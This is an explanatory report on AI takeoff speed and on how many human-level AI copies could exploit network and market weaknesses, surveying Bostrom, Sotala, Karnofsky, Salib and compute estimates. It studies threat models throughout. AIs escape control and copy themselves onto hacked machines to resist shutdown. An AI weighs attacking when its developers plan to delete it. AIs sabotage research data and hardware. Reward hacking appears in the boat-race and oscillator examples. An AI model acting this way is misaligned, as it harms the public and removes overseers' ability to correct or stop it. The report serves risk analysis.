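# Takeoff speed and the danger from human-level AI that can be copied and can exploit weaknesses at scale

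## What takeoff speed and human-level AI mean

*Takeoff* is the passage from AI that is roughly as capable as people to AI that is far more capable. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. Many of the people who first worried that AI might escape human control had a fast takeoff in mind, and they argued at length about whether one was likely. Another worry is that, even without a takeoff, systems about as able as skilled people, running in very large numbers and at high speed, might exploit existing weaknesses in computer networks and financial markets before anyone could respond. To judge this second worry, it helps to know why the speed of takeoff seemed to matter so much and what "human-level" has to mean for the two worries to differ.

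Definitions of takeoff speed vary a little. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped the debate, calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Grace (2014) lays out these definitions in *Superintelligence 6*, her notes for a reading group on the book. The discussion forum LessWrong uses only two categories, with the division between months and years.

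### The intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea behind a fast takeoff in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones, at a growing pace. Good called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion." He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

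Good's view that a machine of ordinary human ability would not pay for itself now looks odd. He was agreeing with B. V. Bowden, who had remarked on British television in 1962 that there was no need to build a machine only as clever as a person, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good added that an ultraintelligent machine could be built for perhaps double the cost. He was thinking of hardware, with enough artificial neurons for one brain costing ten dollars each, or about a hundred billion dollars in total. On that assumption, a second machine costs about as much as the first, and a human-level machine is far too expensive to do a person's job. But a trained AI model is software. Once it exists, running another copy requires only computing power, so Bowden's objection fails even if there is no intelligence explosion.

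Philosophers later tightened Good's argument. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in the review *Artificial Intelligence*, set out the version that David Chalmers gave in 2010: there will be human-level AI; soon afterwards there will be AI that surpasses most people; and soon after that, there will be AI far beyond the human level. The last step rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If C is design capacity and I is intelligence, then C = a × I for some positive constant a. Bales and colleagues point out that multiplying I by a constant makes sense only if intelligence comes in amounts, as length does. If we can only rank minds from less to more intelligent, "ten per cent more intelligent" means nothing. Even if intelligence does come in amounts, each gain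 in it might bring a smaller improvement in design capacity than the last. They add that Chalmers doesn't need the thesis to hold everywhere, or quickly, but only for enough steps to reach AI far beyond the human level.

Bostrom puts the matter as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In the simplest case, the AI does all the work on itself, so optimization power equals its own intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays at a constant k, intelligence grows at a rate of I/k, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, to k × I, the I cancels out and intelligence grows linearly. Both cases have a feedback loop but only the first produces an explosion,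 so whether one occurs depends mostly on how hard each further improvement is.

Bostrom expected progress beyond human level to be fairly easy. A project with human-level software could buy more computers, its system could read everything people have written, and the project would attract money and talent. Eventually it would reach "crossover", the point past which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. Grace was not persuaded, because developers would probably have used up cheap hardware and the readable internet on the way to human level. That is largely what happened. Today's models were trained on much of the internet long before they could do a skilled person's job. Grace also doubted that crossover was near. In her example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves the company 0.05%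 of its working time, which is a very weak feedback loop.

Brundage's review *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* collects several other doubts. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no one place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to get ahead of the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, thought that AI research might one day run into a barrier of growing complexity, which human intelligence may face too.

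### Why speed seemed to decide the danger

If the explosion does happen, its speed determines how far ahead the leading project is. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before the runner-up starts. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. Bostrom looked at six weapons and space technologies of the twentieth century, for which the leader's head start ranged from about one month to five years. A lead of that length would matter in a fast takeoff but not much in a slow one.

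A big enough gap gives the leader what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other respects so large that the leader could take control of the whole world. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay that restates the book's reasoning as numbered premises, gives as its second premise that if someone develops superintelligence, some superintelligent agent will probably gain such an advantage. Brundage explains that, for Bostrom, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and agents with very different goals would all have reason to preserve themselves and acquire resources. If so, an AI with the wrong goals and a decisive strategic advantage would be catastrophic by default.

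A slow takeoff also gives people time to try one safeguard, watch it fail and try another, whereas in a fast one they have only what they prepared beforehand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, similarly argues that the challenges would arrive much faster than human institutions are built to handle.

So it was natural to treat a doubt about takeoff speed as a doubt about the danger. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, drew the connection explicitly in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He noted that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times more productive, it would still account for only a modest fraction of world output, and at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

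One of his supporting reasons depends on people having defended themselves well, which a slow takeoff doesn't guarantee. He granted that a sophisticated AI might do well in an all-out conflict with the completely unprepared world of 2014, but said he would be surprised if this were still true once human-level AI looked plausible. Another commenter objected that an AI need not outgrow the world economy, since controlling a small, well-chosen part of it might be enough. The AI researcher Kaj Sotala later developed that idea into an argument about "crucial capabilities", single skills such as hacking that might be enough to give an AI an advantage well short of world domination.

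### What counts as human-level

All of these arguments start from human-level AI, but the term is vague. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, has no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to add up abilities, and no fixed budget of time or computing power within which to compare performance. People are also not general in any strict sense, because they are adapted to a narrow range of problems. The standards in use therefore differ. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1* requires an AI that can hold a conversation, write an ironic limerick and shop for a Halloween costume at least as well as an average human, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

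Here, *human-level AI* means AI that can do about what a skilled person could do remotely from a computer, leaving aside how fast it runs and how many copies of it there are. Neither of the earlier standards suits a worry about hacking and finance, because most well-educated adults can't break into a computer network or run a trading desk. The restriction to computer work matters little here, since a person can both break into networks and trade in markets remotely.

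Leaving speed and number aside departs from Bostrom's usage. He counts a mind of human quality as a superintelligence if it runs fast enough, and a large enough collective of such minds as another kind. By his definitions, a million fast copies of a competent worker might already be superintelligent, and the claim that the danger needs no superintelligence would be false by definition. To make it a claim about the world, we have to distinguish four things that "human-level" tends to combine: the quality of a system's thinking, the breadth of its skills, its speed, and the number of its copies. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) separates quality from breadth by treating high capability and high generality as two requirements. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, lists speed and number separately when he describes the systems he expects: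 millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Bales and colleagues likewise distinguish "supercapability" from "supernumerosity", and note that numbers alone might give AI systems a great deal of power if the systems cooperated.

An AI with the abilities of an average person and a thousand times the speed would be human-level by the limerick standard but not, at first, by the skilled-worker standard. In an eight-hour day it could do 8,000 hours of work, about four years of full-time work, and an average person can learn a trade in four years. Whether the AI could learn one in a day depends on whether it can retain what it practises, and *A Definition of AGI* found long-term memory to be a critical weakness in the models of 2025. It also depends on the trade. A programmer can run code at once and see whether it works, but someone negotiating a business deal has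 to wait for the other party to answer. Amodei acknowledges that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may hold a fast system back. Speed also wouldn't help with problems that a person of average ability couldn't solve in any amount of time.

An AI system that hacks at an expert level but cannot plan a project is not human-level, because it lacks breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a scale of generality from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and this system would sit far below the fifth and highest level, which covers the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. It might still be the most dangerous of the systems considered here, because someone else can do the planning. A system that falls short of human level can do great harm if what it lacks is easy to supply from outside.

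The remote worker who is competent at everything meets the definition exactly. One such worker, at ordinary speed, poses about as much danger as one new colleague, and large companies hire thousands of people like that every year. So if human-level AI is dangerous without a takeoff, most of the danger must come from its speed, the number of copies, and the harm that a large amount of merely competent work can do.

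Present models match none of these cases, because their abilities are so uneven. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, earned 42 points out of 42 on the problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). The same model scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small unfamiliar games that come without instructions, though this was nearly four times the previous record. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports an even wider gap on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which is strong at programming, scored 3.5%. Three people make a small comparison group, but the difference is large enough to be clear anyway. Both sets of results date from the summer of 2026, and developers have released stronger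 models since, so these figures will go out of date.

An average score is not very useful for judging whether AI has reached human level, because it hides differences between abilities. *A Definition of AGI* scores models on ten cognitive domains, and it gave GPT-5 57% of the score of an educated adult. A person at 57% in every domain would struggle to hold a job, whereas GPT-5 was strong wherever knowledge counted and very weak at storing new memories, which calls for different precautions. A model may therefore pass the level that matters for one kind of harm while it still fails at tasks a child can do, so we shouldn't expect AI as a whole to "reach human level" on a particular day.

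### Software flaws and the intent to use them

This report uses three terms from computer security. A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an attacker could use, such as failing to check who is requesting a file before sending it. An *exploit* is a working way to use the flaw. Building an exploit is a separate job from finding the vulnerability, and many known vulnerabilities never get a reliable exploit. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects only the machines where it is installed. Because millions of machines run identical programs, they can all have the same vulnerability, and an attacker may be able to reuse a single exploit on many of them.

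An exploit does nothing until someone or something uses it. A thief or an intelligence service may direct the AI to do so, or the AI may act on goals of its own that its developers did not mean to give it. Bales and colleagues describe how training can produce such goals. Developers reward a system for behaviour that is a proxy for what they want, and the system learns to pursue the proxy. For example, one program that was rewarded for points in a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect them and never finished the race, which nobody had asked for or foreseen.

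The two cases require different evidence. The danger from an AI with its own goals depends on AI systems having goals in a fairly robust sense, which some researchers dispute. Eric Drexler, for example, argues that developers can and should build advanced AI without such goals. This danger also depends on the system being able to escape its operators' control and find computers to run on. The danger from a person with an obedient AI requires only that criminals and hostile states exist. But people can be deterred, and most want to spend the money they steal, or at least to survive, which limits how much destruction they will aim for. An AI's goals might contain no such limit. The distinction hardly matters to the owner of a vulnerable machine during an attack, because the same exploit works for both kinds of attacker and the same patch stops it.

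## The argument that catastrophe needs no intelligence explosion

Human-level AI could cause a catastrophe with no takeoff at all if the following six premises are true:

1. People, or the AI itself, can copy a human-level AI cheaply.
2. Such an AI can have strong hacking or market skills.
3. Computer networks and financial systems have weaknesses that those skills can exploit.
4. Exploitation can run faster than people can respond to it.
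5. The damage can grow into a catastrophe.
6. Some AI, or some person with an AI, will try.

None of the six involves an AI that improves itself, so someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible could still accept them all. *Catastrophe* here means serious global damage with at least ten million deaths, a threshold Sotala uses. An AI taking over the world is a different outcome and would require much more.

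### How the argument came together

Several writers developed the parts of this argument between 2015 and 2022. *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (Krakovna, 2015) answered sceptics who reasoned that an intelligence explosion sounds like science fiction, so there is not much to worry about. Krakovna, a machine learning researcher, thought an explosion was fairly likely, but she believed general AI would threaten human survival even if an explosion were impossible.

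She gave six reasons. Companies and governments have incentives to build the most powerful AI they can, as fast as they can. Like Bostrom, she expected advanced AI to seek its own survival and more resources, whatever its goals. Optimization can produce things nobody intended. In one experiment, an algorithm meant to design an oscillator instead built a makeshift radio that picked up the signal it needed from nearby computers. Human values are hard to write into code. Even an AI that understood them perfectly might not adopt them. Finally, an AI with internet access could hack thousands of computers and copy itself onto them, which would make it very hard to shut down.

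Most of this list explains why an AI might do harm, or why its makers might fail to prevent it. Only the last item concerns how the AI would do the harm, and Krakovna doesn't discuss how good at hacking it would have to be. Her first reason also assumes that people will keep improving AI until it is well past human level. Even without an intelligence explosion, human researchers might slowly build superhuman AI themselves. So her essay argues that AI could be dangerous without an explosion, which is a weaker claim than that AI could be dangerous without ever exceeding human ability.

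In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), Sotala considered how capable an AI would have to be to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He pointed out that a fast takeoff would be enough, but that there may be other ways. The AI needs some offensive capability that overcomes humanity's defences. He suggested that people had concentrated on fast takeoffs because these make the AI so superior at everything that nobody has to ask which capability matters. Once we do ask, it may not matter much how soon self-improvement hits diminishing returns, or how far above the human level intelligence can go. If attack is easier than defence, a small edge in one field could be enough.

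Sotala relied on the security expert Bruce Schneier for the idea that attack is easier. Schneier argues that attackers benefit from new technology sooner than defenders, and that bureaucracy, law and ethics don't hold them back. Attackers also have to succeed only once, while defenders have to succeed every time. But in the passage Sotala quotes, Schneier adds that society still mostly wins, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy it. He was asking whether this would remain true as technology advances. Attackers may well have the advantage in most encounters while society survives nearly all of them, so premise 5, that the damage can become catastrophic, needs its own evidence.

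Alex Mennen (2017), in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, compared two thresholds. An intelligence explosion starts when AI is sufficiently better than human researchers at building AI. A decisive strategic advantage comes when AI is sufficiently better than humanity at getting its way in the world. Which comes first depends on what AI is relatively good at, since tasks vary a lot in how hard they are for machines compared with people. Mennen thought AI research might be especially hard for AI, because AI could not do it well in 2017. He saw no strong reason to think taking over the world would be harder still. An AI somewhat better than people in a few fields might, for example, find a vulnerability that no person would ever think of.

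Mennen offered this only as a plausibility argument, and the evidence since then has mostly gone against it. Programming turned out to be one of AI's strongest skills, and AI models now help build their successors. However, finding software flaws takes much the same skill as programming, since both require working out what a piece of code actually does. AI might therefore become dangerous at hacking and useful at AI research at about the same time.

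A commenter called dogiv objected to the related point that AI already beats people at strategy games. In a real conflict, dogiv argued, an AI would face people who were using AI themselves, and dogiv thought that beating them together would take considerably superhuman ability. In a strategy game such as chess, a player has to beat the opponent to achieve anything.

A real attacker, by contrast, can do great harm to opponents it could never defeat. The objection is therefore much stronger against a takeover than against a catastrophe.

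In 2018, Sotala introduced the term *major strategic advantage* in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, for an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. The post summarises a book chapter, which later appeared in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024). As the chapter explains, an AI that destroyed most of humanity and itself would have caused a catastrophe without having a decisive strategic advantage, because it would not dominate anything. An AI might also kill ten million people despite defences strong enough to stop it from dominating the world.

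Sotala's examples of the crucial capabilities that could give an AI such an advantage were biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. How good the AI has to be depends on the world's defences, so there is no fixed level of skill at which it becomes dangerous. It needs only the abilities that do the damage, so it could be dangerous even if Hanson is right that intelligence is many separate abilities. His point may still be a good reason to doubt an intelligence explosion.

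Sotala added that people of ordinary intelligence can already cause a catastrophe. Whoever controls the arsenal of a nuclear power could start a world war, and the Soviet Union could produce roughly 90 to 100 tonnes of modified smallpox virus a year. He attributed our survival to the values of the people in charge. These examples show that mass killing doesn't require superhuman intelligence, but not that intelligence is enough, since a president commands weapons that a whole country built. His evidence about hacking was weaker, because cyberattacks had damaged machinery and disrupted emergency services, but he knew of none that had directly caused deaths.

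Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, was the first to make the number of copies central to the argument. Sotala had already noted that cheap hardware might run thousands or millions of copies, which could coordinate on a massive scale without being superintelligent. Karnofsky assumed human-level AI and estimated that the developer of the first such system could run several hundred million copies. He concluded that they could defeat humanity if they worked together against it. They might pay for still more copies by, for example, trading in financial markets.

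Karnofsky, then, treats market skill as a source of money, and Sotala's list of examples does not include trading. Neither source supports the further claim that an AI could do catastrophic damage by disrupting the financial system.

### What follows from the premises

If an AI has the skills and the world has the weaknesses (premises 2 and 3), the AI can do what many competent human hackers and traders already can. Cheap copying means it can do the same harm in many places at once. If the attackers can also act faster than the people responding, they can do much of their damage before anyone stops them. The result could be enormous financial losses or long interruptions to important services, but that is not yet a catastrophe, and the argument needs premise 5 to reach ten million deaths.

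The first five premises concern what can happen. With the sixth, they imply that someone will attempt an attack that could be catastrophic, but not that the attack will succeed. The premises also have to be true of the same systems at the same time. For example, one model might be an expert hacker but cost so much to run that its developer can afford only a few copies. By the time copies are cheap, defenders may have removed the weaknesses it could have exploited.

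Takeover doesn't follow even from all six. An AI that wanted to rule would also have to survive retaliation, hold on to what it had won, and, if it had wrecked the economy, rebuild whatever it needed to keep running. To get to takeover, Karnofsky also assumes that AIs around the world, including those that people rely on for help, take the same side, and that they secure a base where nobody can switch them off. When critics suggest that many competing AIs would balance one another, he replies that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans, but this is true only if the AIs are all on one side.

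In one of Sotala's scenarios, "the wars of the desperate AIs", AIs cause a catastrophe without taking over. Many developers build AIs that are not enormously capable and do not share human values. Each AI reasons that a stronger rival may soon appear, so it attacks early despite poor odds. All of them fail, but several do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

Turchin and Denkenberger use a stricter definition of catastrophe in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, counting only human extinction or the end of civilization. They still hold that one could happen before any AI starts to improve itself. Their example is a computer virus that uses narrow AI. It might be superhuman at finding vulnerabilities or writing deceptive emails, and it could adapt itself to many kinds of hardware. They think the virus would become more dangerous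 if superintelligence were delayed, because there would be more robots and other connected machines for it to attack. But to cause extinction, it might have to turn billions of sophisticated robots against people, and those robots don't exist. The argument is considerably easier to defend with the ten-million threshold.

Sotala separates the claim that AI could become capable of great harm from the claim that it would act on values opposed to ours. Karnofsky also sets motive aside. He argues that very few things could end civilization if they tried, and that if we are about to build one, we should worry even before we know what its goals will be.

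An AI needn't be confident of winning for an attack to make sense by its own lights. Sotala takes a simple model of this from Carl Shulman. Let P be the AI's estimate of its chance of success, and let U be the value it expects from each outcome. It attacks if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

which, provided that success is worth more to it than failure, is the same as

P > [U(cooperation) − U(failure)] ÷ [U(success) − U(failure)]

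Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and continued cooperation 40. It attacks only if it thinks its chance of success is better than 40%. If it learns that its developers will delete it next week, cooperation might be worth only 5, and it would attack if it thought its chance was just over 5%. So a weak AI might act long before it has a decisive advantage. The model assumes that the AI has stable goals and weighs outcomes consistently, which may not be true of real systems. But there are human attackers regardless of what AI systems want, and if we grant that someone or something will try, the argument depends on the other five premises.

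### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

One might expect a capable AI to improve itself before attempting anything else, in which case the danger would still come through a takeoff. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the usual reason, which is that you can probably achieve whatever you want better if you are smarter.

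Mennen noted an exception, which is that an AI able to build a more intelligent AI might choose not to if it didn't know how to make the new AI share its preferences. He thought this unlikely if the AI had an explicit description of its preferences, which it could give to the new AI. Humans and most current AI systems have no such description.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2024, first posted in 2023) developed this into a general argument. Salib, a law professor, takes the standard reasons for people to fear an AI smarter than themselves and applies them to an AI deciding whether to build one smarter than itself.

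Suppose a company trains an AI to make paper clips and rewards it for each one. The AI is bending metal whenever the reward comes, so it ends up caring about bending metal into paper clips. The AI then trains a stronger successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient than bending them, and it comes to care about casting. The company would call this an improvement, but it is a disaster for the first AI, because a more capable rival now wants all the metal for something else. Copying the reward function exactly didn't pass on the first AI's goals, because those are somewhere in billions of parameters that it can't interpret any better than we can.

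Salib describes a small experiment in which researchers observed this kind of mismatch. They rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so the AI learned to collect every key. When the researchers then tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

Salib argues that whether an AI holds back depends on when it acquires three abilities: improving itself, seeing that a successor could be a threat, and aligning a successor with its own goals. The main question is whether it sees the threat before it can solve alignment. If so, it stops and waits; otherwise it never has a reason to stop. Salib expects it to see the threat first, because most people can understand why a smarter AI might be dangerous, while only a few can do advanced AI research and nobody has solved alignment. If alignment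 is easier than improving AI, people should also be able to solve it soon, which would be good news. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while at around the human level, "at least if AIs have their way."

In *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, a LessWrong post, KvmanThinking (2025) combined Mennen's and Salib's points to argue that an AI clever enough to improve itself without losing its goals would already be clever enough to take over. Josh Snider agreed, but replied that if AIs become able to improve themselves, their makers will have them do it, and that earlier versions of Claude and ChatGPT had already helped to create the current ones. Another commenter, faul_sname, imagined a hundred AIs of which ninety-nine refuse to build a successor. The successor then comes from the hundredth, which doesn't care about its successor's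 goals or is wrong about them. KvmanThinking answered that anything with goals will want its successor to share them, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked why we should be so sure that these systems will have goals of that kind.

Current AI systems give the doubters some support. faul_sname observed that an AI agent asked to speed up a piece of code will test whether the new version gives the same results as the old one, but is very unlikely to consider whether the code will help train a competitor.

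A little evidence supports Salib's view, though it comes from games. In the discussion of *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, one participant reported a tabletop exercise in which the misaligned AIs refused to start an intelligence explosion because they didn't think they could control the result. This shows that the idea occurs naturally to people asked to think like an AI, but not that it would occur to an AI. Others in the discussion pointed out that developers might train such refusals away, and that an AI might face the same pressure as a company, because if it refuses, a competitor's AI will go ahead anyway.

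Another reply is that many improvements carry little risk to an AI's goals. Commenters on Salib's earlier, shorter version suggested faster processors, more memory and more copies, perhaps with each copy deleted when its task is done. Salib had argued that even copying can be risky, since an AI that wants *itself* to bend the most metal would be competing with its copy. He agreed that some improvements are safer than others, but answered that the safer ones are less likely to transform what an AI can do.

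That may be a good defence of his view about explosions, but it is not very reassuring about human-level AI, because more copies and faster hardware are what the argument without an explosion requires. An AI could refuse to design a smarter successor and still run a hacking campaign from a million machines. Salib also suggests that AIs might stop *people* from building better AI by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. He presents this as a way AIs might save us from ourselves, but it would also be a large sabotage campaign by systems outside human control.

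The plateau Salib predicted has not appeared, and developers now use AI to build more capable AI. A plateau would leave the world for some time with many human-level systems and no solution to alignment. Salib himself thinks that AI well short of superintelligence could do as much harm as a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that if self-improvement is unlikely, regulators should pay more attention to dangers such as cyberattacks.

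### Too many details

Critics can object that any story about AI catastrophe piles up "burdensome details". Each additional event the story requires makes it less likely, even if it also makes it more vivid. If each of the six premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26%. Sotala reports that critics often go further and dismiss the whole analysis if they reject any one key premise.

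Sotala thinks the complaint is correct about any single scenario, but he replies that there are many scenarios, of the form "A or B or C", and that any one of them would be enough. The chapter contrasts this with an earlier model by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, a fault tree of the kind engineers use to trace how a system can fail. In its upper layers, catastrophe has two requirements: an AI must take off and gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its actions must be unsafe. Each requirement has three conditions of its own, and preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. Sotala's diagram joins its routes with "or", so blocking one leaves the others open. An AI might gain its power through a takeoff, through a crucial capability or because people gradually hand over control, and it might get free by escaping or because someone releases it. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016),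 he had already counted four routes to a decisive advantage, which could occur in any combination.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes almost the opposite complaint, that people describe these risks vaguely and rarely explain step by step how present systems could lead to catastrophe. One story can't easily satisfy both sets of critics. A detailed scenario helps us check whether each step is possible, but to estimate the overall probability of catastrophe we have to consider all the routes together.

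Adding routes to an AI catastrophe strengthens the argument less than it would if the routes were independent. Four independent routes with a 10% chance each would give about a 34% chance that at least one succeeds, but hacking and market disruption both rely on cheap copying and on someone who wants to try. Suppose there is a 50% chance that both of these conditions hold and that, if they do, each route has an independent 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. The total risk is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), or 18%, compared with 10% for one route alone. If market disruption turned out to be impossible, the risk from hacking would remain, but expensive copying would reduce both risks.

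## How copying turns one system into a large workforce

Copying a trained model takes little work because nearly all of the effort goes into making the first one. A language model is trained on text split into tokens, each about three-quarters of a word. The model predicts each token, and the training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that prediction slightly better. Running the finished model requires only the prediction step, which takes about a third as much computation per token as training. Training also covers hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, more than a person could think through in many lifetimes.

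Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, estimates that the computation used to train GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could have generated about 900 billion tokens. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens, so this comes to about 3,400 years of thinking at human speed. A company that has just trained a model still has the chips, and it could use them to run 3,400 copies for a year. The number of copies depends mainly on how much training data the developer uses, which has been growing, and not much on the model's size, since a bigger model needs more computation both to train and to run.

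### Karnofsky's calculation

In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky applied this reasoning to a human-level AI that he imagined arriving around 2036:

number of copies = training operations ÷ (operations per second for one copy × seconds of running)

He assumed that training the system would take 10^30 operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. He adapted both numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated how much computing future AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. The operations used for training would be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the same number of operations could run about 320 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

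The estimate is only as reliable as its two inputs. Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run one copy was about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. With her figure, the computing power used for training would run only 32 million copies. He notes that using all of her central assumptions would raise the total, because she also expected training to take more computing power. The number of copies that can run at once also depends on how long training took. If the developer's chips did all 10^30 operations in four months, they could run about 950 million copies at once. If they took two years, they could run about 160 million.

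Steinhardt's own forecast, for a model in 2030, was much lower than Cotra's. He expected the training budget to be enough for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. Each copy would probably run about five times as fast as a person, so 1.8 million copies could each do a year's work in 2.4 months. He guessed that his number was lower mainly because he expected developers to run short of natural text to train on.

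A developer can also exchange copies for speed by spreading each copy over more chips. In Steinhardt's scheme, k³ copies can be replaced by a single copy that is k² times faster. With k = 5, the developer replaces 125 copies with one that runs 25 times faster, so total output falls to a fifth. This might be worthwhile if the work is urgent and hard to divide. But speed can't be increased this way indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* identifies the delay in sending signals between chips as a critical bottleneck for fast models, because chips that share the work on one token must repeatedly wait for one another's results.

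Amodei expects AI copies to be both numerous and fast. He says the computers that train a powerful AI can afterwards run millions of instances of it, given the size of the computer clusters projected for about 2027. One million copies at 10 times human speed would do as much thinking as 10 million people working at once, and at 100 times human speed, as much as 100 million. He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Such a system is well beyond human level, so only his figures for speed and number are relevant here. The same is true of AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 projection in which a leading company runs about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using just 6% of its computing power.

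Numbers this large were common in earlier forecasts too. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 LessWrong post, quotes the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected developers to be able to run 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents" soon after AGI arrived.

### How many copies existing chips can run

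Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents could run on the AI chips made from 2025 through 2027. They count one continuously running session of a model like those behind today's coding tools as an agent. They estimated the number of chips from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, then multiplied it by the number of sessions each chip can support. *Economic impact of AI*, an overview of Epoch AI's research, gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the number rises to about 1.9 billion.

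An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so each agent supplies the hours of about 4.2 employees. Li and Bye therefore convert their range for the best models to about 140 to 700 million full-time workers. By comparison, about 100 million people in the United States have jobs that mainly involve handling information.

This is close to Karnofsky's number, but it covers all the world's new chips, whereas his covers one developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If one company had a tenth of the chips that Li and Bye count, and used them only to run agents, it could run about 3 to 17 million on the best models. Some of the chips may also arrive late, because data centres take time to build.

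A small test by engineers at the chip research centre imec gives a rough idea of how much hardware each copy needs. For aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), they ran coding agents on their own servers. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could handle 24 sessions of the model GLM-5.2 at once. Kimi K3, a larger and more capable model, needed a server with eight newer chips, which could handle 16. At two or three sessions per chip, a million copies would need roughly 330,000 to 500,000 chips. With 16 sessions running, the K3 server produced 122 tokens a second, or about 7.6 per session, slightly slower than human thought. Large providers can probably do better, since aistack found K3 on its server to be roughly eight times slower than Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent.

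These requirements affect who can make copies. K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights left no room for the model to work in the B200 server's 1.5 terabytes of fast memory. A thief who stole the weights of such a model couldn't run it on a hacked home computer, and splitting it across hundreds of them would make it very slow, so the thief would need data-centre servers. Karnofsky points out that anyone can rent those without showing up in person, but they are not easy to get in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes AI chips as costing tens of thousands of dollars each, with demand still exceeding supply. So the premise that copying is cheap holds best for a large developer or a state, and only on a smaller scale for smaller attackers.

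### From running copies to useful workers

A running copy may not do as much work as a person, and this difference has become more important since 2022. In 2022, chatbots started answering immediately. Today's models often write out a long chain of reasoning first, and agents read files, run programs, check the results and try again. Quartz (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that agentic coding tasks use 1,000 times more tokens than ordinary code reasoning and chat. Karnofsky's formula gives the number of copies that can run, but doesn't account for how many tokens each one needs to finish a task. If each copy needs ten times as many tokens for a task as a person needs thoughts, the copies do a tenth of the work that the same number of people would.

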